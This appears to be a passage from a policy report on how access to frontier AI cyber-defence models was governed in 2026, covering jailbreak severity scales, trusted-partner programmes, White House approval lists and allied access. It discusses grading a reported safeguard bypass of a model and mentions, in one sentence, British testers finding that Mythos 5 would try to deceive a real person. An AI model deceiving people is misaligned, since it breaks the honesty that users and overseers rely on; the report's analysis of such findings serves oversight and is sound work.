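|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets help that existing tools don't give | 0, on Anthropic's tests | 4, the highest score |
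| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | Low, since it mainly unblocked one kind of task | Highest |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or skill with AI models to turn the technique into an attack | Fairly high, since Moussouris found the bypass easy | Highest |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique | Fairly high, for the same reason | 0 while a trusted finder keeps it secret, highest once it is online |
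| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 or close to it |

A zero for capability gain ends the grading, so the Amazon finding's other scores don't count. This makes sense, because getting a model to do what a free scanner does is no threat, however easy or well known the method is. But it means the whole grade can depend on one measurement. If a grader gave the Amazon finding a 1 for capability gain, reasoning that Fable 5 might have done more with harder code, the high scores for ease and discoverability would also count and could raise the grade well above CJS-0.

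The developer can set the final level above the calculated one but not below it. It might raise the level if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix will be ready soon. The rule stops a developer from downgrading a serious finding after scoring it, but not from scoring capability gain too low.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today scores zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. This moving baseline is a problem when developers' safeguards differ as much as FAR.AI found, because one developer's weak safeguards could make other developers' failures look less serious. If attackers can jailbreak a rival's model for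 $300, a grader could count that model among the existing tools and give a new jailbreak of Fable 5 a lower score.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. It keeps capability gain as a criterion, and its other criteria are capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December, so the scale may still change.

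CNAS had proposed its own measures in June, and one of them, depth, is missing from Anthropic's four. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out alone. It belongs on the scale because a jailbreak that fails after one answer might yield a single exploit, but not the dozens of steps needed to take over a company's network.

Agreeing on the measures would not settle who does the scoring. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. A common scale would give researchers something to cite in these disputes,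 but a developer that grades its own model could still end most of them by scoring capability gain as zero.

### When a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model

Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It does not say in either of its posts how severe a jailbreak would have to be for it to take a model off the market. A government could set that threshold at any jailbreak, at one that gives attackers a new capability, or at one that has caused harm.

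If any bypass were enough to take a model off sale, no frontier model could stay on sale, since Anthropic itself thinks a fully robust model is probably impossible. The standard would also penalize developers for being cautious. A developer with a wide safety margin blocks many harmless requests, and a researcher can get any of these through and report it as a jailbreak, so the easiest way for the developer to reduce bypasses would be to block less.

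Waiting for harm before acting is reasonable in some cases. Kumari relays Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, instead of by the jailbreak technique. This helps a company decide how urgently to respond to an incident on its own systems. But it is a poor way to decide whether to keep selling a model, because victims may not discover a break-in for months and may never learn that the attacker used a model.

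New capability is the best of these standards, but it shouldn't be enough. The gain should also be large, attackers should be able to use it without months of specialist work, and the developer should have no quicker way to block it. There usually is a quicker way. For example, Anthropic could send every security-related request to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier. Defenders would lose the stronger model for a few days, but the many more people who use Fable 5 for other work would keep it. CNAS likewise recommends a range of responses, from patching a single jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access.

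If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding did not justify withdrawing Fable 5 by this standard, though officials didn't have those results on 12 June. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak themselves and test it on models from across the industry. In June that would have meant giving the examples in Amazon's report to GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and a few others, and then trying the bypass on harder code. A small team could probably have run the examples from the report over a weekend.

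## Choosing which organisations get access

Classifiers can't tell a hospital's security consultant from a ransomware gang, so a developer that wants to help the consultant has to find out who is asking. Developers do this by naming trusted partners, organisations that may use a restricted model before the general public can, or when the public can't use it at all. During 2026 an organisation could become a trusted partner in three ways: the developer could invite it, it could apply and pass the developer's checks, or the US government could approve it.

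| Arrangement | Who chose | Dates in 2026 | Size | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic | From 7 April, wider from 2 June | About 50, then about 150 more | Makers of widely used software, later also power, water and healthcare |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI, by checking applicants | From February, wider from 14 April | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams planned | Security professionals, vendors, researchers |
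| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI and the government | 26 June to 9 July | A "small group" | Business customers |
| Mythos 5 exemption | Commerce Department | 26 to 30 June | More than 100 | US companies and government agencies |
| Fairwind (Gemini 4 Argon) | Google | From 30 September | Selected partners | Cyber defenders |

### Invitations to Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing so that the makers of important software could search their own code with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The Cloud Security Alliance counts twelve large technology companies among the first partners, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The 150 organisations that joined in June came from over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic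 estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model.

Inviting partners is quick, and it gives the model first to organisations where a single repair protects the most people. But it can leave out organisations such as regional hospital chains, which will never affect 100 million people, and a developer choosing partners on its own judgement will tend to think of companies it already does business with. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers among those they invited.

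The government had some influence over Glasswing before it had any formal role. By 5 May the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, according to Insurance Journal (2026). When Anthropic expanded access four weeks later, it said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic still issued the invitations, but officials could apparently slow them down.

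### Applications to Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI lets defenders apply for access through the programme described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Once individuals prove their identity through a largely automated check, the model refuses fewer of their security questions. Applicants willing to prove more about their work can ask for higher tiers. The highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first gave it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Participants in the programme include US Bank and the security companies Zscaler and SpecterOps, and OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and UK AISI for testing. Approved users still may not write malware, steal data or attack systems without permission.

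OpenAI says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to base access on evidence about the user rather than a manager's opinion, using objective criteria that a computer can mostly apply. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

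This approach can reach far more people than invitations can. But an identity check confirms who someone is and gives little indication of what they will do, so a criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible job might pass. OpenAI therefore also has to monitor how people use the model, and it may limit access for customers who don't let it keep their data or who reach the model through another company's platform. Those limits are a problem for a bank or hospital with good reasons to keep its code off OpenAI's servers.

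The two companies' methods overlap. OpenAI vets the top tier closely, and Anthropic has its own application route, the Cyber Verification Program, through which it plans to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks.

### Government approval of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 users

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but officials asked for a limited preview instead after the company showed them its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. The chosen organisations could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model, but ChatGPT users did not get access at that stage.

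Accounts differ on who picked the customers. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback, with the list due to grow the following week. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. Quartz (2026) calls the result a "government-curated access list". Most likely, OpenAI proposed the customers and officials could veto them. Officials would then have had less power than if they had written the list themselves, but customers they rejected had no way to appeal.

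OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from the developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners who need them, and should not become the "long-term default". According to Quartz, Altman told employees that the curated list was not sustainable in the long term. The company had already argued against central selection in April, before officials interfered with its plans.

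OpenAI's own tests gave only modest support for the restriction. On Firefox and Chromium, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about its benchmarks as a reason for a phased release, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's posted statement that the company had planned to launch openly that day.

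CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. The Center for American Progress argues that this process formalised government approval for the public release of frontier models.

The preview lasted 13 days, which is short if its purpose was to help defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. A partner that found one on the first morning would typically still have been working on the patch when everyone else got the model. The preview makes more sense as extra time for testing the safeguards. OpenAI did use it to continue human red-teaming and to ask partners whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work.

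On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). This was a much stronger form of approval than OpenAI's because it exempted Anthropic from a binding order. The list left out some Glasswing partners, whose access Anthropic and officials were still working to restore on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original ban had cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

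### The White House partner list

The June order asks developers to choose trusted partners together with the administration. But in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, and one said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the developers to the government.

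According to CNBC's source, Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order had called for, would put the White House in charge of approving who gets new models. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) presents it as a way for infrastructure companies and open-source developers to receive reports of flaws and patch them.

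A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally correct, but it poorly describes the GPT-5.6 launch three weeks earlier.

Officials have not published a standard or otherwise explained how an organisation qualifies for the White House list. When they finished the testing framework in August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access under it. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Applicants to OpenAI's programme, by contrast, at least know that they need proof of identity.

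Company programmes have survived, at least in form. On 30 September, Google released its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations, admits only approved teams within them, and forbids partners to resell or share their access. According to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Google's product lead, Tulsee Doshi, told CNBC that starting this way gives Google more confidence in the model and gets a model trained for cyber defence to defenders as soon as possible.

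Google also takes part in the government's voluntary review, so officials may have influenced who got access first. At launch, Google planned to admit paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers next, but *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported no date for a general launch. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* now lists Argon among the models for government customers, which suggests that access has widened.

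### Does early access give defenders a head start?

The case for all these lists is that defenders who get the model first can fix flaws before attackers find them. It depends on four premises:

1. The model finds flaws that defenders can fix.
2. Attackers lack an equal tool for a time.
3. The chosen organisations maintain much of the exposed software.
4. Users install the fixes before attackers catch up.

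There is good evidence that the model finds real flaws. In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

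The severity ratings are less reliable. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as severe as claimed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in Anthropic's ledger of findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the ledger is public, so others can repeat his count. If the 62% rate also applies to the partners' findings, about 6,000 of the 10,000 flaws they reported as serious were that severe, which is still a large number for one month.

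The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to check. UK AISI's tests give him some support, since GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack as often as Mythos Preview did at first. Anthropic replies that publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. That is a good reason to withhold the flaws, but researchers could still compare several models by having them search the same code after its maintainers have patched it.

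It is much more doubtful that attackers lack an equal tool. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but attackers need only one good model with published weights or weak safeguards. On 17 July, 101 days after Glasswing began, China's Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. That comparison concerns general performance, and a model can match its rivals on ordinary tests but still be worse at writing exploits. Still, it suggests that defenders may have less than the 6 months at the low end of Anthropic's range.

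David Sacks sees Kimi K3 as evidence against restrictions in general. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warned in June that restricting America's best models could undercut the president's strategy for the AI race. After Moonshot's announcement, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race". He is right that a long restriction makes little sense if competitors catch up in three months. But a short lead also makes the first weeks more valuable to defenders, so it is a better argument for brief restrictions than for none.

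The choice of organisations is the strongest part of the argument for Glasswing. When Mozilla uses the model to repair Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, whereas a bank with the same model mostly protects itself. Choosing the developer's biggest customers, or companies with good connections in Washington, would protect the public less for the same number of places. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and sends the results to maintainers, who benefit without needing access to the model.

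Most of the head start is lost while fixes are being written and installed. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, which counted flaws of every severity, puts the total at 97 patched out of 1,596 reported across 281 projects. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the usual 90-day period between finding a flaw and publishing it, and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that the small number reflects a problem. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

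Garrity's count, nearly five months into the project, showed only slow improvement. Of 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source software, 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed. Even if all 421 were among the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about three-quarters of those 1,596 would still have been unpatched.

Companies that repair their own code do much better. Anthropic reports that businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the difference to not having to go through volunteer maintainers. Patches also have to be installed, which can take time. A hospital may need weeks to test an update on equipment it can't switch off, and meanwhile attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw in the old version.

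An example with invented figures shows how little time partners may have to find flaws. Suppose attackers get an equally capable tool 150 days after a new model is ready. The government has the model to itself for the first 30 days, and users need 60 days to install a fix after someone finds a flaw. That leaves partners 60 days to search. If they find a flaw after day 90, some users will still be exposed when attackers get their tool.

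| Case | Lead over attackers | Government-only access | Installing fixes | Days left to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 150 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Attackers catch up in 101 days | 101 | 30 | 60 | 11 |
| Fixes take 90 days to install | 150 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Partners start at the same time as the government | 150 | 0 | 60 | 90 |

Giving the government access a month before partners takes away a third of the time partners would otherwise have to search for vulnerabilities. The delay may be worthwhile if testers find a serious problem in the safeguards, or if agencies use the month to repair federal systems. However, installing patches faster gains just as much time without making anyone wait for access. Paying open-source maintainers to handle vulnerability reports might therefore protect more people than giving another hundred companies access.

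### Favouritism, commercial advantage and exclusion

Critics of government selection worry that officials will reward friends. Roytburg and Nolan report a warning that such an informal system makes discrimination possible. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes John Coleman of FIRE, an American free-speech group, calling the arrangement a "power grab". Combs also reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with concerns about its moves in June.

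A developer can unfairly favour some applicants too, and it has a financial reason to put its largest customers first. Officials may also know things the developer doesn't, such as that foreign spies are already inside an applicant's network. This is a strong reason to let officials object to particular applicants, but it does little to justify letting them write the whole list. Developers could publish their criteria, propose the partners and give officials a few days to object. Officials would explain each objection at least to the developer, so a rejected company would have some chance of learning what to fix.

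Early access is also worth money. When the preview began, Sol was OpenAI's strongest model for coding as well as hacking, so a software company with access could build products faster than a rival without it. The advantage is small in a 13-day preview, but it would grow if every new model went to the same partners first. Stan (2026) makes a related complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that big companies have read the rules themselves while open-source developers were largely left out. Limiting partners to security work would remove much of the advantage from early access. Google's ban on resale and sharing removes some of it, but doesn't stop a partner from using Argon for its own products.

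Small firms and independent researchers lose the most when access lists are short. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members after its June expansion. Defenders of short lists can answer that small firms benefit when their suppliers patch, and that they can use public models in the meantime. Anthropic sells a scanning tool built on its public models, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

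Giving access to software suppliers works for a small firm that runs standard software and keeps it up to date, but not for a water company whose control system was written by a now-retired contractor, because no supplier will search that code. Application schemes like OpenAI's suit such a company much better than invitations, provided somebody on its staff has time to apply and act on the results.

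### Leaks from trusted partners

Each new partner is another place where access could leak, through a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a careless contractor. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the restricted period, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%. A programme with thousands of members should assume that outsiders will get into some accounts.

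A leaked account does limited damage, because the developer can notice unusual use and close the account. Google's rule that only approved teams may use Argon makes such use easier to notice. A stolen list of unpatched flaws is worse, because nobody can take it back. According to Garrity's figures, more than 23,000 of the candidate flaws in open-source software had not reached Anthropic's ledger. Many of these will turn out to be false or trivial, but the rest would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

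Other people can find the flaws on the list, so keeping it secure doesn't solve the problem either. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Attackers who find a flaw first won't patch it, so a developer that finds flaws faster than people can check and report them improves security less than the number of flaws it finds suggests.

### CISA's late access to Mythos Preview

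Governments can also allocate access badly among their own agencies. CISA, the US government's main civilian cyber defender, helps run Gold Eagle, but according to DiMolfetta it got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, at least 55 days after Glasswing's first partners began work. By then, private companies had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws.

In the example above, 55 days is more than a third of the lead. CISA would also have been an unusually good early partner, because a flaw it finds in software that many agencies share can lead to repairs across the government. There may have been good reasons for caution, such as concern about showing sensitive federal code to a company's model. Those concerns should have been handled by agreeing on security terms in April, but the rules were still unclear in June.

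## Access for allied countries and foreign nationals

Defenders and testers in allied countries, unlike CISA, were not part of the government that was setting the rules. They lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else, and some were among the last to get it back.

### Location, citizenship and headquarters

A government that wants to reserve a model for its own country can restrict access by the user's location, the user's citizenship, or where the user's organisation is headquartered. The table shows who would have access under each rule if a model were reserved for the United States.

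| User | By location | By citizenship | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa at an American AI developer in San Francisco | Admitted | Barred | Admitted |
| American analyst at a French bank's New York branch | Admitted | Admitted | Barred |
| American engineer at a US company's London office | Barred | Admitted | Admitted |
| British tester at UK AISI in London | Barred | Barred | Barred |

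Every rule bars the British tester, even though UK AISI has found some of the most important problems in these models. None of the three criteria distinguishes a friendly government from a hostile one, so an allied testing institute always needs its own exception.

American officials used all three criteria in 2026. The June order restricted access by citizenship, which excluded Anthropic's own foreign staff. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department began restricting access by organisation instead. According to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), approved companies no longer needed a licence for their foreign employees, but the restrictions still applied to companies not on the list. A French engineer could then use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank, but probably not at a French bank in the same city.

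The November rule on advanced chips considers both where the chips are going and where the buyer is headquartered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sending such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now requires a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying users that have an American headquarters or parent company. An American firm's data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian firm's. Headquarters requirements can also harm companies from allied countries. Holland & Knight point out that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under the same rule, and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. The rule covers chips, not models, but it is the best available guide to how officials set access restrictions when they have time to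 write formal rules.

It makes most sense to grant access to a restricted model by organisation, rather than by a user's location or citizenship. Users can fake their location with cheap software, and developers can't easily check citizenship. An organisation can sign a contract, vet its staff and lose its access if one of them misuses the model. The best argument for also considering citizenship is that some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, for example through relatives at home. This justifies care with a few countries, but it hardly applies to Canadians. The location of an organisation's headquarters is a poor basis for granting access, because it doesn't show how well the organisation protects its accounts or how many people depend on its software.

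### How foreign users fared in 2026

Mythos Preview went first to about 50 organisations, most of them American. Foreign banks, regulators and governments asked for access, or at least for details of the flaws it had found, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. On 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard, citing the Financial Times, names Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. The organisations added included NATO, Samsung, the payments network SWIFT and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

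After the June announcement, the EU and Anthropic still had to negotiate ENISA's access. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported. The two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European staff used its model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. On 10 September, 100 days after the announcement, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5. There was already a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not get it, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes.

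The US export controls were in force for only 18 of the 100 days of delay, and some of the remaining time was spent on terms that Europe itself wanted. The US government may also have added to that remaining time, since Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over its international partners when the controls ended.

OpenAI gave European institutions access to its models sooner than Anthropic did. In the spring it gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At the start of July, the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and still had no access to Mythos. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber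 and then, within about a week of its launch, GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because Astra was going on general release anyway and Mythos 5 was not.

Britain had the best access of any ally until September, but that access was not secure. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute could do nothing, since it has no legal power to demand a model. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's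 technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The White House request may not fully explain Britain's loss of access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI. But ENISA already lacked that version on 10 September, two weeks before Politico's report. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter in which AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Either the White House made its request earlier than the press reports suggest, or Anthropic had other reasons to keep the model in the United States.

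Japan, South Korea and India are in a weaker position than Britain. The access reported for them in June came through Anthropic's invitations to particular organisations, which give their governments no claim to the next model. Japan does have a testing institute modelled on the British one.

The EU has some legal powers over these models and now also wants an international agreement. At a meeting around 1 December, the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, told Politico that the EU should be united in promoting one. Hungary had also proposed stationing independent evaluators in frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

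### Should the home country come first?

The administration said it made the British wait because the developers are American, so American testers should check their models first (Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026)). That alone explains little of the wait, because American testers could go first and the British could start a day later. There are better arguments for home-country priority.

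One concern is that any new partner adds to the risk of a leak, and American officials can't easily investigate or prosecute a foreign partner's staff. However, officials accepted a similar risk in June when they approved more than 100 American organisations at once. Adding one British government institute seems unlikely to raise the risk enough to justify excluding it.

Another concern is that foreign testers who learned which models the NSA had designated as covered could work out roughly where its classified threshold lies. This concern is reasonable for most countries but weak for Britain and Canada, which already share a great deal of intelligence with the United States. UK AISI could also test a model without knowing whether the NSA had designated it.

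Access also gives the United States leverage. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes frontier models as a new instrument of American influence. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, even though the White House was restricting their access to models. The leverage may have contributed to their decision, but Europeans have their own reasons to want a secure supply of chips and minerals, and the Commission said at the time that its legislation was "not up for negotiation". Such leverage also weakens quickly once another country offers a model that is nearly as good.

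The best argument against home-country priority is that allies and Americans run the same software. American banks send payment messages through SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, and millions of Americans carry Samsung phones. If those companies lose access to a model that would have found a flaw, their American customers stay exposed too. Anthropic said most of the organisations it added in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries beyond their own (Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*).

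This argument doesn't cover everyone. A flaw in the tax software of one Spanish region mostly affects Spain, so sharing a restricted model with that region does little for Americans. An American government that cared only about Americans should still want foreign suppliers of widely used software on the list, but would have much less reason to add every allied ministry.

Americans also benefit from allied testing. In July, British testers discovered that Mythos 5 would try to deceive a real person, and they published the finding. If American and British testers each need 30 days and work at the same time, the developer can launch after 30 days. If the British must wait for the Americans to finish, either the launch slips to day 60, which few developers would choose, or the British test a model that the public already has.

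### Have allies turned to other models?

RUSI predicted that the June cut-off would push allies towards their own models and lead other countries to Chinese models with published weights. So far, there is more evidence of countries planning such moves than of countries switching models.

In Britain, a coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes support for European AI tools and infrastructure. RUSI mentions both alongside the June order. The order probably didn't cause them, since projects of this size take months to prepare, but it may have made them easier to fund.

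The examples from outside Europe have the same problem. Singapore's national programme was already building on Alibaba's Qwen when RUSI wrote about it during the suspension. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, but that count includes downloads by hobbyists and by people who never used an American model.

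Allied governments' actions since June suggest that restricted access has not driven them away from American suppliers. ENISA kept negotiating for access to Mythos over the summer, and Britain lobbied in the autumn to have its access restored. The clearest case of substitution is the EU's use of cyber models from OpenAI, another American supplier, while it waited for Anthropic's.

None of this refutes the prediction, because a government that decided in June to stop depending on American models would still be writing the tender in December. Narayan argued in his October speech that Britain should develop more technology itself. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere told Axios that governments plan to work with American suppliers where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere, a Canadian competitor of the American developers, would gain from that.

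If allies do leave, they will probably adapt existing open models before they build their own. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that if trends continued, a single frontier training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster to run it would cost about ten times as much. Very few countries could pay that alone. Adapting a Chinese model with published weights costs far less, and the US government cannot cut off access to it.

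American companies have tried to reassure customers. Microsoft, for example, promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. That promise might deter a weak order, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter it received.

### Proposals for sharing access

Under **mutual recognition**, one country's institute would test a model and others would accept the result. Developers could then deal with one or two institutes instead of a dozen. Ten other countries have already set up bodies like UK AISI, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use UK AISI's open-source testing tool, Inspect. The institutes would still have to exchange results in confidence and agree on which results should delay a release.

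However, allies using the same tool can still reach different judgements, and if they all rely on one institute, they share its mistakes. That is a real risk when tests can disagree as much as they did over Astra. Allies also can't sensibly recognise a verdict based on an NSA benchmark they aren't allowed to see. Even if they do recognise a verdict, defenders still need access to the model itself.

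RUSI suggests starting with a shared vocabulary for kinds of access and published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes a partner trusted, then adding formal standards later. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to have a part in the process so that standards are "synchronized" and not imposed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles, which he plans to make the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, so agreements between two or three governments look more likely than a global one for now.

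Belfield's **allied public-private partnership** is much more ambitious. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool money and train frontier models together at a heavily protected site, starting with a pilot project. Allies would supply what the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making equipment, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

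Belfield compares an allied project with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race with adversaries, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind a national project with strict controls, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate.

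The partnership would give allies bargaining power, because a country that supplies chips or money can threaten to withdraw them. But it might not give them a vote. Belfield expects the US government would notify and consult allies but make the final decisions itself. Under that arrangement, European governments might have received only a warning before they lost access in June. The companies would also have to want the partnership, and those that can still pay for their own training runs have little reason to share control.

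**Hosted access under joint rules** would be the quickest to arrange, because ENISA and Anthropic have already negotiated one version. The model would stay on servers controlled by the developer. Governments would agree in advance how each vets its own organisations, who may read the access logs, and how much of a user's systems the developer can see. If those terms had existed in June, ENISA could have skipped much of its negotiation, and so could the next dozen agencies waiting for access.

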